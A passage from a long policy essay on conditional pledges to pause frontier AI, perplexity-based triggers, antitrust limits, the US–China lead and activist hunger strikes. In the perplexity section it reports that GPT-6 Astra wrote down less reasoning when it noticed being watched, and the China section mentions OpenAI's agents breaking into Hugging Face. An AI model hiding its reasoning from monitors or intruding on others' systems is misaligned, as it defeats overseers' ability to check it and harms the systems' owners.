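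The pledge needs to define the slowdown as precisely as the trigger, because "slow down" could mean anything from a two-week wait to a complete halt. Someone outside the company also has to decide whether the trigger has occurred and whether the company has slowed down as promised. Otherwise the company's own managers will be interpreting ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which is Irving's main objection to conditional pledges.

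A company that breaks a public promise usually damages its reputation, but it can reduce the damage by disowning the promise in advance. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. An investor who bought shares expecting Anthropic to slow down would therefore have little ground for complaint if it didn't.

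The table applies the four tests to the three statements and, for comparison, to OpenAI's 2018 Charter.

| Statement | Named trigger | Defined act | Way to check | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Partly: every competitor pauses | No: he would argue for a pause | No | No |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Partly: frontier rivals slow down or pause | Partly: slow down or pause, for an unstated time | Partly: it requires checks but names no checker | No |
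| Altman, October 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Partly: a careful rival is likely to succeed within about two years | Yes: stop competing and start assisting | No | No |

Anthropic's statement is the best of the three from 2026, though the company could ignore it and suffer only embarrassment. In 2018, when OpenAI had much less to lose, it promised a more definite act than its chief executive did in 2026.

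### Whether such a pledge ever falls due

Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's statement in June as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." Simple arithmetic supports this. If four American rivals and four Chinese developers all had to join, and each independently had an 80% chance of joining, the chance that all eight would join is about 17%. If the pledge named just two rivals, the chance would rise to 64%, but the companies that signed would be exposed to competition from every developer left out.

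A pledge can fail even if everyone is sincere. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each promise to stop once the other two have stopped, each can wait for the others forever without breaking its word. The condition for stopping has to be something that can happen before anyone stops, such as the last company signing the pledge.

Defenders of conditional pledges can reply that a pledge lets rivals know an agreement is available. In an assurance game, where a company will pause if it is confident enough that its rival will too, that information could change what both companies do. But talk alone gives little reason for confidence. In the example used earlier, a company that races gets 2.5 if its rival pauses and only 1 if its rival races. So even a company that plans to race wants its rival to pause, and would gladly make a promise that encouraged this. Rivals learn more from a pledge that would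 be damaging to break, because a company that planned to race would be reluctant to make one.

Even an empty pledge has some use outside the game. Once Google and Anthropic have both talked about stopping together, neither can easily tell its employees or Congress that no rival would consider it. Anthropic also promised in June to talk with policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other AI companies over the following months about options for coordination, so activists can ask what came of those discussions.

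### A pledge that would pass

A pledge by Anthropic that met all four conditions might look like this:

> Thirty days after Google and OpenAI have both published this pledge, we will halt every training run above 10²⁷ operations for 90 days. METR will inspect all three companies' computing records, decide whether each has halted, and publish its decision without asking us. If METR finds that another company is still training, we may resume. If it finds that we are still training, the bank holding our $10 billion deposit will pay it to outside safety researchers.

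Training the models behind Claude and Gemini takes about 10²⁷ operations, or individual calculations, according to the South Korean article *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론* (OhmyNews, 2026). The limit would therefore apply to the next flagship models but not to small experiments. METR would have to count linked runs as one, or a company could evade the limit by splitting a large run into pieces.

The deposit has to be larger than what a company could gain by cheating. A 90-day delay would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about $5.4 billion in a quarter with the same revenue as its third, by the rough method used earlier for a six-week delay. A deposit of $10 billion is nearly twice that and about 4% of the combined cash that Anthropic held in June and raised in November. A company that cheated might also take customers from those that kept their word, so the deposit could need to be larger.

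The pledge leaves out Meta, SpaceXAI and all the Chinese developers. Its 90-day limit restricts how far these developers could catch up, and the three companies could renew it if others joined.

### How anyone would check

METR already works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but such a pledge could not take effect until Google gave it access too. OpenAI complained on 30 November that it had to make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and its rivals do not know this about OpenAI either.

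A complete halt is easier to verify than a delay to one model. To verify a halt, an evaluator who can see the computing records only has to check whether a large run is under way. To verify a delay, the evaluator also has to know when the run was due, and a company can invent that date afterwards. Outsiders can't see the planned date for Anthropic's current delay, but Anthropic could give METR its training schedule before announcing any future delay.

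Rules with exceptions are even harder to check. During its 14-day wait, Anthropic may use a new model for alignment, security and safety work but not to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which projects qualify. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge this, but he doesn't report that anyone is doing so or recording which projects use the new model.

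### Perplexity as a shared trigger

In November OpenAI proposed a trigger that depends on the models rather than on rivals' actions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity and use that measure in common safety standards. OpenAI supported the idea in a 30 November post signed by Altman and Brockman.

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the test text has N tokens, then

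log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N tokens

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69. Lower scores mean better predictions.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the scores at which OpenAI saw new abilities. The middle column below shows these scores as probabilities, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

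| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further major abilities, as yet unknown |

These differences look small, but Pachocki argues that they bring sudden changes nobody predicted. He therefore wants developers to agree on a score they will not pass until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. This method is already becoming less reliable, since GPT-6 Astra wrote down less of its reasoning when it recognized that someone was reading. Once developers reached the milestone, they would move on to the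 next limit.

Pachocki didn't propose a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Without a specific limit, nothing would trigger a slowdown. A limit just above 0.70 would stop developers before the range where he expects the next surprises, but OpenAI hasn't committed to one.

#### What the score misses

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists four weaknesses that Pachocki himself concedes:

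- Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- The score doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It doesn't capture advances made after pretraining, such as models that reason before they answer.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller improvements will represent larger gains in ability, so the limits would have to be set closer together.

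The most serious weakness of a perplexity limit, for a pause, is that it leaves out training done after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period. A company close to a limit today could likewise stop improving its pretraining and move its researchers to reinforcement learning.

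Comparisons between companies' models fail partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 100-character passage equally well, each with a total log-perplexity of 20. If one company's software splits the passage into 25 tokens and the other's splits it into 20, their scores per token are 0.80 and 1.00, and the second model appears to be far behind. Dividing by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens solves this. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested such a measure, bits per byte, though companies would still need to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data.

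Microsoft has shown that two companies can compare scores when they want to. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, divided in the same way, and published a score of 0.819. Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too, though he says securities law may prevent Anthropic from doing so until the quiet period after its share listing ends on 14 December.

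Even an imperfect score might be a better trigger than a limit on computing power, because companies keep finding ways to build stronger models with the same computers. The score would work best alongside tests of what finished models can do, which Mowshowitz reports Anthropic prefers. Developers would then have to stop when they reached either limit, so they could no longer avoid the rule by moving researchers from pretraining to later stages.

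### Why an agreement may be illegal

American antitrust law protects customers from competitors who agree not to compete. The Sherman Act forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause could look like one of these, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

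A good motive may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. Felstead cites a Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might treat AI more leniently because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside the market. But a company that relied on such leniency could face years of lawsuits and have to pay triple damages if it lost.

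The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause work on it and other developers should pause work on similar models. Felstead compares three versions of their scheme. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the risk is low because the companies have made no agreement. A formal contract between them carries the most risk. If each company instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a formal contract between the companies, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

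This creates a difficulty for the model pledge above, because its trigger, act, checks and penalty would help prove in court that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were. A company can reduce the risk by making its pledge vaguer, but a vaguer pledge is easier to ignore.

A company that publishes a conditional pledge on its own also takes some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had described on a public call how the company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. Valassis settled. The commission might view a public offer to stop training for safety reasons differently, but a company's lawyers would probably want to ask the commission first.

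#### The waiver Amodei wants

In September Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without creating a legal problem. According to Constantin, he wanted governments to permit these talks but didn't think they had to take part. In his essay, Amodei wrote more generally that some forms of coordination on pace were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

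A waiver for talks would not necessarily cover a pause that resulted from them. A promise by federal agencies not to prosecute would also leave the companies open to lawsuits from customers and state attorneys general. It would have no force in Europe, where the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Lawfare has published proposals for a more durable solution, in which Congress would pass a law protecting cooperation on safety, as it already has for sharing information about cyberattacks.

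In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They propose a structure for safety talks that could be used until Washington provides real leadership. Their suspicion is reasonable about many smaller steps. OpenAI, for instance, didn't need an exemption to publish its perplexity scores. An exemption could also protect the kind of cartel warned about in The American Conservative.

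"Ruse" goes too far if it means that the legal obstacle is imaginary. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the threat of antitrust scrutiny can deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. A binding pause among competitors is much riskier under antitrust law than the joint testing and shared research Felstead has in mind. He favors only a narrow exemption for AI companies, with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. Activists could judge a request for a waiver by whether it covers only specified safety measures and lets the public see what the companies agree to.

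### The pact that Altman hinted at

On 12 September, the day of Amodei's first essay, Altman suggested that the companies might soon have a coordinated plan. He wanted the industry to put egos and competition aside, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*. A month later, Khaleej Times reported that Altman had suggested the leading labs might be close to announcing a pact to slow development.

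Around the same time, an interviewer asked Altman about bringing together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google to discuss common safety measures. "I think that will happen," he replied, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. He was predicting a meeting, which falls short of an agreement.

As of early December, the companies do not appear to have announced any agreement to slow down. The White House accord they signed doesn't limit the pace of development. On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proposals. Amodei wanted a law and a waiting period, while Altman and Brockman wanted shared standards based largely on perplexity. If the two companies had been close to a pact, they would probably have settled on the same measure first.

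### Binding everyone by law

A law would avoid most of these problems. If Congress ordered every frontier developer to stop at a given threshold, the companies would be obeying the law, which Felstead observes is not a conspiracy. No American company would have to wait for another to sign, and a regulator could punish one that cheated. OpenAI also wants governments to set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop".

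On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for such a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* outlines them, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, adds details of the first two.

1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would also disclose serious incidents publicly.
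2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators would have employee-like access to each company.
4. Companies would wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced successors.
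5. Companies would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

The fourth principle already has most of what a good pledge needs. The trigger is that a company completes a new frontier model, and the act is to keep that model out of research on its successors. The evaluators from the third principle could check compliance, and the law would provide the penalty.

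The wait would have little effect while people still do much of the research, but if AI took over the research, it would firmly limit the number of new model generations per year. Even if models could design and train their own successors almost instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, each built with the help of the last. A 60-day wait would allow about six, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait about 26. The wait wouldn't limit how large each improvement was, which is why Amodei also needs the safety thresholds in his fifth principle.

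The law's details will determine which companies it restrains. David Sacks objects that Anthropic's lobbyists have been asking Congress to cover models trained with 10²⁵ operations, because the law could then apply to a start-up that only adapts an open model of that size. OhmyNews gives a figure a hundred times higher for today's frontier models, so Congress could answer his objection by raising the threshold and still cover Anthropic and its main rivals.

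Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing development isn't enough. He and Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, and he replied to Amodei's essay that "Laws are better" than blog posts. Amodei's speed limit doesn't have a bill yet, and Tech Trenches notes that Amodei named no legislative text, sponsor or committee for it.

Until it does, Anthropic could make the speed limit a conditional pledge by promising to extend its own wait from 14 days to 60 when OpenAI and Google adopt the same rule. Its lawyers would have to check the wording, but the companies would give up far less than in a pause because they could keep training and selling models throughout. If OpenAI and Google refused even that, activists would have good reason to doubt that either would agree to stop.

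## Whether a slower United States would lose its lead to China

Congress could order every American developer to slow down, but it has no power over DeepSeek or Alibaba. A pact between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would also leave out these Chinese companies. The United States can therefore argue, as each company does about its competitors, that China would overtake it if it slowed down alone. The Trump administration has used this argument to oppose a slowdown.

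### The case for staying ahead

Soon after Amodei's September essay, Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to "keep it that way", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. He added that "whoever wins AI, wins". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he said much the same on 20 November, the day after he met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

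Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more specifically that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay at the frontier. He also blamed Chinese models for every AI-based attack, which is wrong, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. But a country under attack does need AI that can keep up with the attacker's.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, an older essay from Situational Awareness, argues more broadly. It predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and that an authoritarian state could use it to conquer other countries and completely control its own people. It adds that every month of lead will matter for safety, so its argument amounts to Plan C applied to countries.

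*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei agreeing with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Amodei expects Chinese projects to take alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. If those projects avoided disaster, he thinks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If the lead is seven months, American companies can delay by at most seven months in total, however dangerous their models turn out to be.

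The government's opposition also makes it harder for companies to act together, because they want Washington to pass a law or waive antitrust rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. Trump told Fox News in November that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

### How far behind China is

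Most estimates put China six to 12 months behind the United States, though they measure different things. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares test scores, while Epoch AI's estimate, cited by ChinaTalk, uses model release dates.

| Estimate | China's lag | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | About 6.5 months | How long ago American models scored as well as China's best do now |
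| Epoch AI | About seven months on average | Time between public releases of comparable models |
| ChinaTalk | About nine months | Epoch AI's figure plus two months for models that American companies keep to themselves |
| Anthropic | Six to 12 months | How far the large Chinese developers trail Anthropic |

The two months that ChinaTalk adds are a personal estimate by the article's author, who argues that American companies often use their best models internally for months, while Chinese ones tend to rush to release theirs. For Mythos, the size of the gap depends heavily on the starting date. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai predicted in June that China would match Mythos before the end of the year. If a Chinese company did so at the end of December, the gap would be about six months measured from Anthropic's general release of Mythos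 in June, but about ten months measured from when Anthropic began holding it back.

*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Stanford's AI Index, which found a performance gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. That figure doesn't contradict the other estimates, since even a small difference in scores can take months to close.

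The gap in a particular skill can also be smaller than the average gap. According to ChinaTalk, China is closest in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software with little help. A small gap may be most dangerous in this skill, because a model that has it can help build its own successor or break into other people's systems.

### What Chinese developers gain by following

ChinaTalk describes Chinese developers as "drafting", like a cyclist who rides behind the leader to face less wind. The best-known form is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Followers can also save money by waiting, because the practice tasks and specialised data used in training often become much cheaper within months.

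The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that distillation shortens China's lag behind the United States by about 6.5 months. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If models improve with computing power as they have in the past, this gap should put China about 13 months behind without distillation. Subtracting the 6.5 months leaves a lag close to the one Epoch AI observes.

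ChinaTalk adds those 6.5 months to Epoch AI's seven to estimate that China would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind. The author suspects the true figure is a little higher, because distillation is only one kind of drafting. But there is little evidence for the 6.5 months, and some of it comes from DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model.

Chinese developers distil on a large scale. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of exchanging more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect anyone harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have reduced the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding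 a model's reasoning also does less to protect its coding skills, because Claude's users can still see the code it writes and the steps it takes.

If these defences work, China should fall further behind whether or not American companies slow down. By Amodei's reasoning, the companies could then delay longer without losing their lead.

### If the government limited computing power

ChinaTalk considers two ways to slow American AI. In the first, the government restricts the resources companies use to build models, such as computing power or AI that automates research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each improvement in AI takes several times more computing power than the last. A company that gives up half its chips therefore loses much less than half its progress.

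If a 16-to-one advantage is worth 13 months, as in the Institute for Progress's figures, each of its four doublings is worth roughly 3.25 months.

| Computing power American companies give up | Advantage left | Lag without distillation | Lag if distillation still saves 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months |
| Three quarters | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | None |

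Giving up half would shorten the United States' lead by about three months. Giving up three quarters could eliminate the lead, though this is probably too pessimistic, since Chinese developers would have less to copy as they got closer. The loss would also be gradual, because American companies would start from their present position.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. He puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one, which by the same calculation amounts to about ten months instead of 13. But he considers the chips themselves more important than a few months of research. As AI improves, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and workers, both in the economy and, if necessary, in the military. A slowdown that left American companies with their chips would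 let them speed up again if China got too close.

### If companies held their models back for longer

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before release. This doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, so it wouldn't satisfy activists worried about what happens inside the companies, but it might not reduce the American lead at all.

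Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it at once, and Chinese developers match it in August. If the company instead waits until July to release it, Chinese developers can't learn from the model until then. If they still need seven months, they will match it the following February, 13 months after the company finished it. Customers would still see a seven-month gap between American and Chinese models, but the real gap would have almost doubled.

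This is the best case for the United States. Chinese developers could still learn from models already on sale and would make some progress on their own. ChinaTalk concludes more modestly that delays would probably preserve the real gap and might widen it. It expects American companies to lose some revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese companies.

### What could overturn these estimates

#### Theft

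A Chinese developer that stole the weights of the best American model would have the whole model without having to train it, and the American lead would immediately disappear. A longer wait before release would give thieves more time to try, but racing doesn't protect the weights either. A company that takes six weeks to secure them, as Anthropic says it is doing, may protect more of the American lead than it gives up.

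#### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies depend heavily on American chips that they smuggle in or rent abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers there. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips provide another fifth.

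The US government is trying to close both routes. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips in November, and Nvidia announced that it had begun tracking where its chips are. Tencent's president has admitted that the company will train its models more slowly. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai are at greater risk because they have no other business to fund them while they wait for chips.

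By the calculation above, losing every rented chip would set China back only about six weeks. Losing the smuggled ones as well would bring the total to nearly three months. The real damage could be greater, since a company that suddenly loses its servers may have to abandon a training run. By the same calculation, if U.S. controls failed and China doubled its computing power, it would gain about three months on the United States.

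Washington may not be able to keep its export controls on chips tight. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that China could respond by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. American limits on computing power might also weaken the controls. American customers now buy the chips that Nvidia can't sell to China. If they had to buy fewer, Nvidia would have more reason to lobby for sales abroad.

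China is also building its own chips. The bank UBS thinks domestic manufacturers could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That would make China much harder to cut off from chips, but it wouldn't make the two countries equal in computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's this year and 2% next year.

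#### One national project

China could also catch up by pooling its chips in a single project. The American advantage of 16 to one is less useful if several companies share it. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which a Chinese project has 10% of the world's AI computing power and the leading American company has 15% to 20%. The paper still puts the American company ahead, but by the calculation above, its extra computing power would be worth only two or three months, before accounting for any distillation. For now, China's computing power remains spread across large companies and start-ups. If the Chinese government began to gather it into one project, a slowdown would become much riskier for the United States.

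#### A follower that speeds up

Chinese developers might also work faster if they had less to copy. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly said distillation could help ByteDance close the gap with Claude but would make it hard to overtake Claude. If American companies released fewer models, other Chinese developers might reach the same conclusion and do more original research.

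Chinese developers have produced important ideas before, especially for saving computing power. However, ChinaTalk doubts that companies with few chips will keep finding better methods than those with many, since having fewer chips means running fewer experiments. A slower United States wouldn't give Chinese developers more chips. Over a few months, they would probably lose more from having less to copy than they would gain from being more original. This is much less certain over several years.

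### What it means to lead

These estimates count the lead in months, but Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, asks what the United States is supposed to be leading in. One country can have the best model on a general test while another has better robots, more factories or stronger cyber defences. Bauschard argues that a lead matters only if it lets one side do something to the other that the other can't stop. Chinese AI that could break into American weapons systems without American AI detecting it would be a serious advantage, unlike ranking one place higher on a leaderboard.

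Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei mostly asserts the danger of a Chinese lead rather than demonstrating it. Amodei fears that AI will escape human control, yet when he discusses China, he assumes AI will obey whichever government owns it. Bauschard warns that a very large American lead could also be dangerous. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage, they might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI while they still could.

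Other people think China is already winning in open models. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, notes that people downloaded Qwen, Alibaba's open model, three billion times in six months. He argues that Amodei's plan would stop American companies from competing, because nobody can withdraw an open model once the public has downloaded it. This is a reasonable objection to some of the rules Amodei wants, but a weaker argument against slowing down, since China gained its lead in open models while American companies were racing.

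On a trip to Washington, Zilan Qian asked people how large a lead over China the United States needed before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she argues that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". Whenever American models are clearly ahead, people point to some other Chinese advantage, such as talent, electricity or data.

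Qian considers most of China's claimed advantages exaggerated or irrelevant to a short slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the chips to use the extra power for training models. Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation. Activists could ask officials who make this argument how large a lead would be enough.

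David Sacks shows how flexibly the argument can be used. He has warned that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". Yet in September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down. While he worked at the White House, he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, though he could reply that more exports would keep other countries dependent on American technology.

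### How China responded

The Chinese government did not welcome Amodei's essay as an offer. Asked about it on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that fearmongering and confrontation would damage the global governance of AI. Beijing also described the calls for a slowdown as part of a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar.

Chinese state media accused the American companies of protecting their own position. In Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), an analyst called the slowdown proposal an attempt to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". The newspaper also pointed to Anthropic's share listing and huge contracts for computing power, much as American critics had. In its other article, it argued that the companies calling for a slowdown and the officials opposing one both wanted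 to contain China. An industry expert, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down.

Global Times speaks for a government that would benefit if Washington dropped its chip controls, so its account of American motives deserves some suspicion. Ma's prediction was also too strong, since Anthropic has delayed a training run. But the newspaper is right that Amodei wants to preserve the American lead, because he says so himself. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he wants to stop China from buying advanced chips, renting them abroad or distilling American models, and that he thinks these measures could widen the gap over the next three to five years.

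This makes a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. Amodei's proposal depends on the lead so that American companies can slow down without being overtaken, but the measures that protect it give China a reason to distrust an American offer to slow down together. If China agreed, it would have to accept second place for as long as the agreement lasted. Chinese leaders might still agree if they became frightened enough of losing control of AI, or if the United States offered something in return, such as access to chips.

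### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments nonetheless agreed in late September to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the talks would also cover how to test advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

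Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Bessent announced the agreement the next day, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes it. China's official news agency gave a broader account, reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

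As of early December, the two governments do not appear to have agreed to any slowdown. Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition and that American companies had to keep their lead. The Commerce Department had again restricted China's access to chips three days before the leaders met, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

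Amodei expects a general speed limit to be the hardest agreement to reach, because each side would gain so much by cheating. He thinks narrower agreements are more realistic, such as a ban on certain dangerous uses or joint tests for the worst risks. The Shenzhen agreement is one of these. The incident channel might be more useful to supporters of a slowdown, since Chinese leaders may take the danger more seriously if they hear about accidents directly. Requiring Chinese developers to report their own accidents would also help.

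### One company's pause and a national slowdown

Trump and Bessent worry about the whole country slowing down. Companies that use their argument to refuse a pause of their own are making a different claim that is much harder to defend.

China's lag is measured against the best American model, whichever company built it, so a pause by the third-placed American company wouldn't change the national lead. If the first-placed company paused, the lead would shrink by no more than that company's advantage over the second, which is a few months at most, and a six-week pause couldn't shrink it by more than six weeks. Chinese developers would also have one fewer new American model to learn from. A company that left the race permanently could do more harm, for example if its researchers moved to China, but Qian's figures suggest that few of them would.

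If all the American companies paused for six weeks and China continued at full speed, a seven-month lead would fall to about five and a half months. A complete halt of a year would be much riskier. Chinese developers could probably match the last American models within seven to nine months. After that, they would have no leader to follow and far fewer chips than the American companies, but they might still move ahead before the year was over. American companies would then have to catch up, though with much more computing power than the Chinese.

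The argument that slowing down would give China the lead is weakest against demands that barely affect speed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes this point about rules that require companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities, because complying costs very little compared with a training run. Embedded evaluators would also barely slow a company down, so one that refuses them because of China should have to explain how they would delay it by even a week.

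## What companies have given up under activist pressure

Between September 2025 and November 2026, activists asked frontier AI companies for concessions ranging from a meeting to a permanent halt. They fasted, marched, blocked a doorway, signed a letter and resigned. The companies did some of what activists wanted, mostly the parts that required them to give up less, and usually after an accident had given them another reason to do it.

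### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reports that he demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI and use its resources to negotiate an end to the global race. He also demanded that Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. Reichstadter gave a security guard a letter requesting a meeting, but two weeks later the company had not publicly replied. Futurism reports that the strike lasted 30 days and that Anthropic went on developing Claude.

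A few days after Reichstadter began, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, started a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. He asked for much less than Reichstadter did. He wanted Demis Hassabis to say he would release no more frontier models if the other frontier labs also stopped (Thubron, 2025, *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*). Trazzi thought that if enough leaders said this publicly, it would lead to "global coordination around a pause". He fainted after about a week and stopped on the advice of two doctors. Denys Sheremet, who had travelled from Amsterdam to join him (Dazed, 2025), continued the strike.

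Four months later Hassabis gave Trazzi part of what he wanted. When a Bloomberg journalist asked him about a collective pause in January, he answered "I think so", according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). Trazzi's new group, Stop The AI Race (2026), described the answer in its invitation to a protest march in March and added, "Public pressure works."

The group's only evidence for this is that the answer came after the hunger strike. Its own invitation gives a reason for doubt, because it also quotes Amodei telling the same forum that he would agree to a pause with Hassabis "right now" if coordination were possible. The hunger striker outside Amodei's office had demanded an unconditional stop, so Amodei apparently came to support a conditional pause without a protester suggesting it. Both leaders may have just said what they thought when asked, though the hunger strikes might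 still have prompted the question.

### The marches of 2026

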